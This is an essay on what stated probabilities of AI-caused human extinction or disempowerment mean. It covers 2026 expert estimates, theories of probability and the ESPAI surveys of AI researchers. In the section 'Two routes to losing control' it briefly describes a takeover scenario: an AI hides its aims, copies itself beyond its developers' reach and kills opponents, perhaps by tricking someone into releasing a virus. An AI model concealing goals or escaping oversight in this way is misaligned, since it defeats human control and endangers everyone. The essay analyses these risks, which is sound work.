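# A 10 percent chance that AI disempowers humanity: what such probabilities mean, how they are elicited and how to act on them

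## What does someone claim who says there is a 10 percent chance?

Researchers, forecasters and executives in artificial intelligence often state a probability that the technology will end human life or permanently take control of the future away from people. Such a number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. People informally call this credence p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The figures vary widely. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put his below 0.01 percent in 2024. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99 percent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent for Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

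The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to state probabilities when they argue. The programmer Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a 2009 comment. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with spreading it. Few outsiders knew the term until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, began to warn the public.

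The 10 percent figure reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. His team studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

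A day later the BBC asked Hinton whether he agreed. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", said it would be very foolish to assume 1 percent, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. This is weaker than stating a credence of 10 percent, because Hinton accepted the number as one of several acceptable estimates and rejected only a much lower one.

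### Four parts of a claim

Coxon gave no percentage in that sentence, and "could" is compatible with both one chance in a thousand and nine in ten. L’Express and a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), still attribute the 10 percent to him.

Hubinger's claim has four parts. The event is the death of every human, the cause is AI, and the deadline is about September 2036. The fourth part is the conditions. He attached none, so the natural reading is that his number already allows for whatever he expects companies and governments to do in the meantime. Every number of this kind has these four parts, whether or not the speaker mentions them, and the same person can honestly give a very different number if one of them changes.

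The 10 percent may refer to extinction or to severe disempowerment. Extinction means that no human is left alive. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means this literally, with the last human drawing a last breath. Severe disempowerment is a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, whether or not people die. It would include a world where eight billion people live in comfort but can never again overrule the machines that run it. "Existential catastrophe" usually covers both extinction and severe disempowerment.

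A lesser catastrophe is a disaster that kills many people or destroys a great deal of wealth but leaves humanity able to recover, so anyone who gives a probability for one has to choose a threshold. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Scribner prints a chart from what appears to be the same study, with 12.8 to 21.5 percent for individual kinds of harm, so the 10 percent may be closer to a lower bound than a central estimate. A reader who sees only "experts say 10 percent" could easily mistake this for Hubinger's claim, although a million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the people now alive.

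People use "doom" to mean different events. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he means only extinction by AI. Other people include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Chivers (2026) reported under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The choice of event can change the probability a lot. In a 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", Christiano gave roughly 20 percent to an AI takeover, but close to 50 percent to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

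Some of these estimates can still be compared, because a broader event is always at least as probable as a narrower one that it contains. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Human extinction by 2036 would include a billion deaths by 2050, so anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent for the former must also put the latter above 10 percent. Differences in definition therefore can't explain the disagreement with the AI forecasters.

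The rule has limits. Severe disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a probability for "a million deaths" puts no floor or ceiling on it.

Someone who counts only disasters caused by rogue AI systems should usually give a lower probability than someone with the same beliefs who also counts misuse. Scribner divides the feared paths in this way, into people using very powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It is unclear from Hubinger's sentence whether he would count a pathogen that kills everyone if a terrorist group designed it with a chatbot's help. GDN Online notes that he did not spell out how he thought AI would wipe people out. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was more explicit in October 2026. He gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom, and he counted cases in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal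 role.

A forecast needs a deadline, a point Harford takes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied how well experts predict. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis can't be proved wrong, because "crisis" is undefined and "soon" has no end date.

Deadlines also change when people repeat a forecast. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The bullet-point summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes this to "this decade", though the article itself gives his wording correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him accurately but then restates the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". I would guess that people attached Coxon's deadline, "end of the decade", to Hubinger's number.

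If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10 percent chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger would presumably give an even lower figure for 2030, since he called the risk from present models low and worries about systems that don't exist yet.

It is unclear what period Hinton's numbers cover. In the BBC interview he accepted 10 percent within a decade, and 凤凰网 adds that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less. In October he told the Guardian 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*. A steady 10 percent per decade would add up to 27 percent over three decades (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Either he thinks the danger shrinks after the first ten years, or he doesn't intend such precision. The second reading fits his remarks better,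 since he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the risk is serious, as with a car that has a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

**The conditions.** A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another thing happens. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption and averages over everything that might happen. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50 percent in October 2026, on the condition that someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose a person shares that 50 percent, thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone builds such a system by 2036, and sees no danger otherwise. Then:

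chance of doom by 2036 = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

The same person can truthfully say "50 percent" to one interviewer and "10 percent" to the next. Conversely, two people who both say "one in a million by 2032" may hold very different views, if one thinks nobody will build advanced AI by then and the other thinks it will arrive and behave well.

The probability also depends on how people respond to the warning. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 30 percent if nobody acts and 5 percent if governments do, and think there is a 20 percent chance that nobody acts. Their overall figure is then 0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5, which is again 10 percent. The experts in the MIT study gave their estimate on the assumption that nobody introduces further safeguards. In September 2026, by contrast, the programmer behind 15.ai, a speech-synthesis site, expected people to keep finding ways to intervene and so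 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent.

Before September 2026, the best-known 10 percent figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. It was the median answer to a question about how likely it is that humans will fail to control advanced AI and that this will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. That question has no deadline, so a researcher could answer 10 percent to it and 1 percent to Hubinger's version without contradicting themselves.

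| Who | Figure | Event | Cause | Deadline | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | above 10% | all humans die | AI, route unstated | about September 2036 | none stated |
| AI researchers in ESPAI (median) | 10% | extinction or severe disempowerment | humans fail to control advanced AI | none | none stated |
| Experts in the MIT study | 10% | over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | AI systems | five years | no further safeguards |
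| AI forecasters described by Harford | below 5% | about a billion deaths | AI | 2050 | none stated |

### Two routes to losing control

In a sudden takeover, an AI system far more capable than people conceals its aims until it can win, copies itself beyond its developers' reach, and then disables or kills anyone who could stop it. Such a system might emerge if AI systems helped build their own successors faster than people could study them. The weapon usually suggested is an engineered virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that he finds it easy to imagine such a system tricking a person into making and releasing one. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would more likely fail, because the work depends on many steps in exactly the right order.

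Gradual disempowerment could happen without a plot or a single decisive event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more and more of that work at lower cost, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the bargaining power to object. Each step can look sensible to the firm or state taking it, since holding back may mean falling behind competitors. The paper argues that the loss of influence could become irreversible. In the worst case, people no longer control enough resources to stay alive, and gradual disempowerment also ends in extinction.

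Someone who pictures only sudden disempowerment will leave the gradual kind out of their estimate, often without noticing. Gradual disempowerment also makes it hard to judge whether the event happened by a forecast's deadline, because observers could disagree for years about whether humanity had already lost control.

### Odds, medians and means

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Ten percent is 1 to 9, and 50 percent is 1 to 1. Differences near the ends of the scale are easier to see in odds than in percentages. For example, 99 percent and 99.99 percent look similar, but the odds are 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1, about a hundredfold apart. Odds also make it easy to work out the effect of new evidence. Suppose someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 9 learns of an event that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming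 as if it isn't. The odds double to 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18 percent.

A group's result depends on how one summarises its members' answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 percent, the median (the middle answer) is 5 percent, and the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) is 20 percent. If the most worried person moves from 82 to 97, the mean rises to 23 and the median stays at 5. Surveys of AI researchers show the same lopsided pattern of many low answers and a few very high ones, so a headline that reports the mean will sound much more alarming than one that reports the median.

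## What can a probability mean for an event that happens at most once?

If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Human extinction can happen at most once, so we can't check an estimate of its probability this way. Humanity will either be extinct by September 2036 or not, and both outcomes are compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. So it isn't obvious what would make that estimate better than 1 percent or 50 percent. The answer depends on what a probability is, which philosophers have long disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers the main proposals.

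### Frequencies and physical chances

On the simplest frequency account, which John Venn developed in the nineteenth century, the probability of an outcome is the share of actual cases in which it occurs. This account fails when there is only one case. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. By the same rule, the probability of extinction from AI is either 0 or 1.

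Richard von Mises instead defined probability as the value at which the frequency settles in an infinite, imaginary series of trials. He accepted that this rules out probabilities for single cases, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, has "no meaning at all for us". On his view, Hubinger's number is meaningless too. One could try to define it as the share of many imaginary Earths with advanced AI on which humanity dies out. But someone would have to decide what those Earths have in common, such as their companies or laws, and we could never observe on how many of them humanity survives.

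Even when there are many past cases to count, the frequency depends on which group is used. The share of people who live to 80 is different for men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and a non-smoking male philosophy professor belongs to all three groups. Each group is a reference class, a set of cases that someone treats as similar enough to supply a starting frequency. Someone estimating the risk from AI could use past inventions as the class, or past encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, and would get very different answers. Frequencies are still useful as evidence, but a person has to judge which ones are relevant.

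A physical chance is a tendency in the world itself, independent of what anyone thinks. Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements like "this radium atom has one chance in two of decaying within 1,600 years". Some later versions of his idea allow a single atom on a single occasion to have such a tendency, so a unique event could have one too. But nobody can find out its value for an AI catastrophe. A physicist works out the atom's chance from a law that covers all radium atoms, and no known law covers civilisations that build machines smarter than themselves. Donald Gillies objects to all single-case tendencies because, he argues, statements about them can't be tested. David Lewis thought that chances between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism. If he was right and the world is deterministic, the chance of extinction is already 0 or 1, and we don't know which.

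Suppose that there is such a chance anyway. Lewis's Principal Principle tells a rational person who knows the chance, and has no better information, to adopt it as their credence. Someone who doesn't know the chance has to average over the values it might have:

credence = sum over each possible chance x of (credence that the chance is x) × x

The result describes that person's beliefs. So even people who believe in physical chances are reporting a credence when they say "10 percent".

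Timothy Williamson defends another kind of objective probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. This could apply to a single event, just as the evidence in a murder case can point more strongly to one suspect than to another. If such probabilities exist, someone's p(doom) can be mistaken before anyone knows the outcome. But Williamson offers no procedure for measuring them and thinks we should resist demands for one. Frank Ramsey criticised an earlier theory of this kind by John Maynard Keynes, saying that he could not perceive the supposed relations between evidence and conclusion and that other people disagreed about them. Hubinger's number could be his best estimate of the evidential probability, but it is still his own degree of belief.

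### Probability as degree of belief

Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti both treated probability as a person's degree of belief. In the preface to his 1974 textbook, reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability with belief in fairies and witches. He meant that probabilities express people's uncertainty and don't exist in the world for them to discover. On this view, an event doesn't have to repeat to have a probability. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) explain in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* that he justified the rules of probability by requiring a person's beliefs to be coherent, and that he doubted whether any event strictly repeats.

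Ramsey and de Finetti measured belief through bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 10 cents, your credence in the claim is 0.10. Real bets measure belief imperfectly, as Ramsey knew. Placing the bet can change the outcome (someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake), and the prize can lose its value if the event happens. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. For extinction, the bet therefore has to be hypothetical, and credence is measured by the odds a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone could collect.

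A person's probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose an AI disaster that kills a million people can come from either misuse or a loss of control, but not both. A forecaster gives 6 percent to the first such disaster by 2036 coming from misuse and 7 percent to its coming from a loss of control. On another day, she gives 10 percent to a disaster of either kind by 2036, although her earlier answers add up to 13 percent.

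She is willing to trade $100 tickets at her own prices. An opponent sells her a misuse ticket for $6 and a loss-of-control ticket for $7, and buys from her, for $10, a ticket that pays out on either. She is now $3 down, and nothing that happens later can change that:

| What happens by 2036 | Her two tickets pay her | She pays on the ticket she sold | Her total, with the $3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
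| Disaster from misuse | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| Disaster from loss of control | $100 | $100 | −$3 |
| No disaster | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. If she had said 15 percent for either kind, the opponent could have reversed every trade and won $2. She avoids a certain loss only by saying 13 percent, the sum of the other two numbers. According to the Dutch book argument, anyone whose credences break the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that loses money for certain, so rational credences obey those rules. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against you if your credences obey the rules.

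Ramsey mentioned the argument only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers still dispute what he intended to show with it. He thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how the options are offered. Our forecaster has this problem even if she never bets, because she values the same prospect at $13 when it comes in two pieces and at $10 when it comes in one.

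The Dutch book argument shows only that probabilities should be coherent, which is an easy standard to meet. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent are both coherent, as long as each man gives the remainder to the opposite outcome. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from either of them alone. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and Galavotti, who think de Finetti's slogan has fed the suspicion that on his approach "anything goes". That suspicion would be roughly correct if coherence were the only standard.

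The philosopher James Joyce argues for coherence from accuracy rather than from bets. One measure of a credence's error is the squared gap between it and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives 10 percent to extinction and 85 percent to its opposite has a total error of 1.5325 if extinction happens and 0.0325 if it doesn't. Moving to 12.5 and 87.5 percent lowers these to 1.53125 and 0.03125, so the coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever happens. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with lower error in every outcome. But the argument doesn't show whether 12.5 percent is better than 1 percent, because that depends on what happens.

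Ramsey went further and proposed judging a belief by the habit that produces it. If someone tends to infer that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of confidence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. There is no such proportion for extinction. We can still test a forecaster's habits on other questions, but we need a further argument to show that good habits in forecasting elections or software releases carry over to forecasting extinction.

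### One number, different states of mind

Two researchers can both say 10 percent for different reasons. The first thinks she understands how AI might kill everyone, and that it works like a ten-sided die with one fatal face. The second is torn between two theories. He gives 20 percent to the theory that advanced AI systems tend to acquire dangerous goals, which would make the chance of extinction 50 percent, and 80 percent to the theory that they hardly ever do, which would make it near zero. His credence is about 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0, or 10 percent.

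They would pay the same price for a ticket today, but they would react very differently to new evidence. If an experiment gave a result four times as likely if the alarming theory is true, the second researcher's odds on that theory would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and his credence in extinction would rise to 0.50 × 0.50, or 25 percent. If further work settled whether the theory is true, he would end up at 50 percent or close to zero. The first researcher was never in doubt about the mechanism, so none of these results would change her estimate.

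The second researcher is also 80 percent confident that a decisive investigation would bring his number down to almost nothing. That is no reason to lower it now, because his possible future credences average 10 percent (a 20 percent chance of 50 percent and an 80 percent chance of roughly zero), as they must for anyone who follows the rules of probability and expects to keep following them. He can therefore say "I'll probably turn out to have been worried about nothing" and still hold a 10 percent estimate, though people sometimes hear the remark as a retreat from it.

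The resilience of a credence, a notion from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is how little the credence would move if new evidence arrived. For example, if you know nothing about a coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, your credence in heads is 50 percent, and a single toss that lands heads raises it to 67 percent. If you have already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises your credence only from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent.

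Keynes made a similar point in 1921. He wrote that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of the evidence. The balance of the evidence is how far it favours one side. The evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight.

Weight usually brings resilience, but a dogmatic person's credence can be resilient without having weight. Someone who decided at age fifteen that the chance of doom is exactly 10 percent, and who treats every later development as irrelevant, has a very resilient credence with no weight. To learn what a stated 10 percent is based on, one would have to ask the speaker what evidence they have and what would change their mind. Hinton's remark that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate suggests that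 he thinks the weight is low. Hubinger's one sentence doesn't indicate whether the weight is high or low.

### Ranges in place of numbers

Some philosophers think that a single number misdescribes a belief that rests on so little evidence. Keynes doubted that every probability has a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. One alternative is an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee inside one person's head, a picture it traces to Joyce and Adam Elga. Each member has precise, coherent credences that are compatible with the evidence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for extinction run from 1 to 40 percent, the person's credence is that whole range.

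A published range can reflect different definitions of the event rather than an imprecise credence. Aaronson's estimate varied from 5 to 50 percent depending on the definition of doom, and he might have a precise number for each definition.

Joyce's main argument for imprecision is that a single probability doesn't show the weight of the evidence behind it. A credence of 50 percent describes the tested coin and the unknown coin identically, although you know much more about the tested one. If you use sets of probabilities instead, you can assign exactly 50 percent to the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100 percent to the unknown one. The statistician Peter Walley adds that when there is little information, even clever reasoning won't find a uniquely reasonable answer. Elga, though he argues against imprecision, gives an example of the problem. A stranger on the street pulls a tube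 of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems invented, and the same may be true of a probability of doom stated to the nearest percentage point.

Precise judgements can also produce a range. Suppose you are 60 percent confident that someone will build superintelligence by 2050 and 50 percent confident that the methods for controlling such a system will be inadequate by then, but have no idea how the two are related. The same research might speed up both capabilities and control, or a rush to build might leave no time for safety. You can then infer only that the probability of superintelligence by 2050 with inadequate control methods is between 10 and 50 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 30 percent would assume that the events are independent, which your evidence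 doesn't support.

A committee of probability functions preserves information that a range alone would lose. Every function in the committee must assign extinction a probability no higher than that of either extinction or severe disempowerment, even if the ranges for the two events overlap almost completely.

Defenders of precise credences reply that resilience already captures the difference between the coins. New evidence would change the 50 percent credence more for the unknown coin than for the tested one, and ordinary probabilities can represent this. This seems right as a description of belief, but it can't justify a preference for betting on the tested coin, since both bets have the same expected payoff. Advocates of imprecise credences think that preference is reasonable.

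The most puzzling objection to imprecision is dilation, which Roger White illustrated with a painted coin. Suppose you know nothing about some claim. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the correct answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "yes" facing up. Before the toss, every member of your committee gave heads 50 percent. Now they know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. A member who thought the claim 90 percent likely therefore gives heads 90 percent, and a member who thought it 10 percent likely gives heads 10 percent. Your credence in heads has widened from exactly 50 percent to the whole range from 0 to 100. It would have widened just as much if "no" had landed facing up.

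White thinks that this is absurd, because if you know you will have the wide range whatever you see, you should have it now. A defender can answer that if people with different opinions about the claim saw the same thing, their probabilities for heads would spread out in the same way, and none of them would have made a mistake. The committees that result from "yes" and from "no" also differ, even though their ranges for heads look alike. These replies make dilation less alarming, but they also mean that the width of a range can no longer serve as a simple measure of how little evidence someone has.

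Belief inertia is a more practical problem. A person who claims total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100 percent, can't learn from ordinary evidence. The evidence changes each probability within the range, but the range as a whole stays the same. Walley accepts this and replies that ranges slightly short of total ignorance do respond. For example, evidence that favours doom four to one would turn a range of 1 to 50 percent into one of about 4 to 80. People who say of AI risk that "nobody can know anything" may not want a belief that evidence can't change.

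Elga's 2010 paper "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" criticizes how people would act on ranges of probability. In its example, you know you will be offered two bets in turn on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second reverses these payoffs. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere between −$10 and $15, so refusing it seems permissible if your credence is imprecise. But refusing both means passing up a guaranteed $5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences could rule this out.

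Critics then found a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged it in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that this rule gives odd advice in other cases, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it. Philosophers still disagree about how to act on a range of probabilities, but Elga's example does not show that people who lack a precise credence ought to have one.

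Ranges are also hard to grade. No numerical scoring formula for ranges can ensure that people always expect their best score from reporting exactly what they believe, which is the property forecasters want most. Lyon (2017) proposes a compromise in which a person has a range and a best guess inside it, and presents empirical results in support of using this extra information when combining people's estimates.

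### Own impressions and deference

A stated 10 percent is also ambiguous because it could be either the speaker's own impression or their all-things-considered credence. An own impression is the credence a person reaches by working through the arguments and evidence themselves. An all-things-considered credence also takes account of what other people think. A programmer might study the arguments and come away 40 percent confident of catastrophe, then settle on 15 percent after noticing that most people she respects are below 5 percent. Her own impression is 40 percent and her all-things-considered credence is 15 percent, and she could honestly report either.

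Deferring to an expert is often sensible. Haim Gaifman used the term "expert probability" for a credence that someone strives to match. If you treat a weather forecaster as an expert on rain and she gives a 10 percent chance of it, you should too. But you first have to choose your expert, and for AI risk that choice is most of the difficulty, since no one can match both LeCun and Yampolskiy.

Mixing own impressions with all-things-considered credences distorts a poll. Suppose five people's own impressions are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 40 percent, with a mean of 9.6. They talk, and each moves halfway to the mean. Four of them now say 5.8 percent and the fifth says 24.8. The mean is still 9.6, but the gap between the highest and lowest has halved and the median has almost tripled, although nobody has learned a new fact about AI. A newcomer who treated the four similar answers as independent would count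 the fifth person's opinion several times. Own impressions are therefore more useful for pooling views, while all-things-considered credences are more useful for deciding what to do.

### Forecasts that people act on

Predicting a disaster that people could prevent may lead them to prevent it, which might undermine the forecast, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on the moon.

The earlier example of a 30 percent risk if nobody acts and a 5 percent risk if governments do can show when this happens. Suppose the probability that governments act is four times the published forecast, reaching certainty at 25 percent. If a forecaster publishes 30 percent, governments are certain to act and the risk is 5 percent. If she publishes 5 percent, governments act with probability 20 percent and the risk is 25 percent. Publishing either forecast makes it wrong. But if she publishes 15 percent,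 governments act with probability 60 percent and the risk is 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 30 = 15 percent, which matches her forecast. So a forecast of a preventable event can remain correct after publication if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it.

A stable forecast can be impossible when the reaction to it has a sharp threshold. If governments always act on a forecast of 10 percent or more and never on a lower one, then publishing any number from 10 upwards makes the risk 5 percent, and publishing any number below 10 makes it 30 percent, so no published figure is correct. The forecaster can still consistently believe that the risk is 30 percent if she publishes a low number and 5 percent if she publishes a high one, but she can't express that in one public number. Real governments are less predictable than this, and uncertainty about where the threshold lies smooths out the reaction and makes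 a stable forecast possible again.

A frightening forecast could also raise the risk by persuading rival states to race for control of the technology. Suppose that any forecast above 20 percent would start a race, which would raise the risk from 5 percent to 40 percent. Then a forecast of either 5 or 40 percent would be correct if people believed it.

One person's estimate probably has little effect of this kind, though a figure that many experts repeat might have more. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by giving the two conditional numbers, 30 percent if nobody acts and 5 percent if governments do. People's reactions to the forecast can change which condition comes true, but not either number.

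## How do surveys put the question to AI researchers, and what do they answer?

Hubinger, Hinton and Aaronson each chose their own event and deadline, which makes their numbers hard to compare. A survey removes part of this problem because many people answer the same question. The main survey of AI researchers on this subject is ESPAI, which AI Impacts has run four times under the researcher Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

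In much of ESPAI, respondents estimate when AI will be able to do things like fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or replace a surgeon. The survey is known mostly for its questions about extinction, which are a small part of it.

### Who answers

AI Impacts invites researchers based on their publications, regardless of their views on risk. In 2022 it wrote to researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and almost four times as many people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on both rounds. In the 2023 sample, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the sample as a whole, so the longer invitation list probably doesn't explain the changes between the two years.

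A survey advertised as asking whether AI will kill everyone would mostly attract people with strong views. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by paying respondents and revealing little about the content in advance, so that researchers who find talk of extinction silly had a reason to take part and no obvious reason to ignore the invitation. Even so, only 17 percent of the people it contacted took part in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, so non-response bias is still possible. In 2023, 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and over 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it.

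Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6 percent about its timing. Grace and colleagues infer that campaigners did not dominate the sample, which seems right. But it also means that most of the probabilities come from people who know a lot about building AI and have spent little time thinking about how it might end humanity. Keynes would have said that such estimates have little weight. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

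AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they can't reflect the warnings of September 2026. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws its list from. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at such a company.

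### Three versions of one question

In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Since chance decided who saw which version, the three groups should have held similar opinions, and any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. In all three versions the event is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

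- The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause this event.
- The control version asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
- The century version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The general version covers both misuse and rogue AI, while the control version arguably excludes misuse. Neither has a deadline, and none of the three versions includes any conditions.

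Respondents also have to interpret the word "similarly". Two researchers who agree completely about what will happen could still give very different answers, because one may think that a comfortable life under machines nobody can overrule is as bad as extinction, and the other may think it is pleasant.

Every respondent also got a separate question, which asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divide 100 percent among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (the question gives human extinction as an example). Unlike the other three questions, this one asks for a conditional probability. It also defines the event less precisely, since a respondent could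 count a permanent world dictatorship as extremely bad even if the dictator were a human whom AI had not disempowered.

The table's means and medians for the three extinction questions in 2022 and 2023 come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the journal article. A dash marks a figure that neither they nor Portfolio give.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
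| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three versions together | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
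| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column needs care because Grace and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. They write in one place that 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, and in another that the same share gave at least 10 percent. Only the second can be right, because if 51 percent had given more than 10 percent in answer to the control version, its median would have been above 10 percent.

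In 2023, the question about losing control of AI produced the highest estimates, although loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. This is an effect of the wording and doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, since nobody answered both versions.

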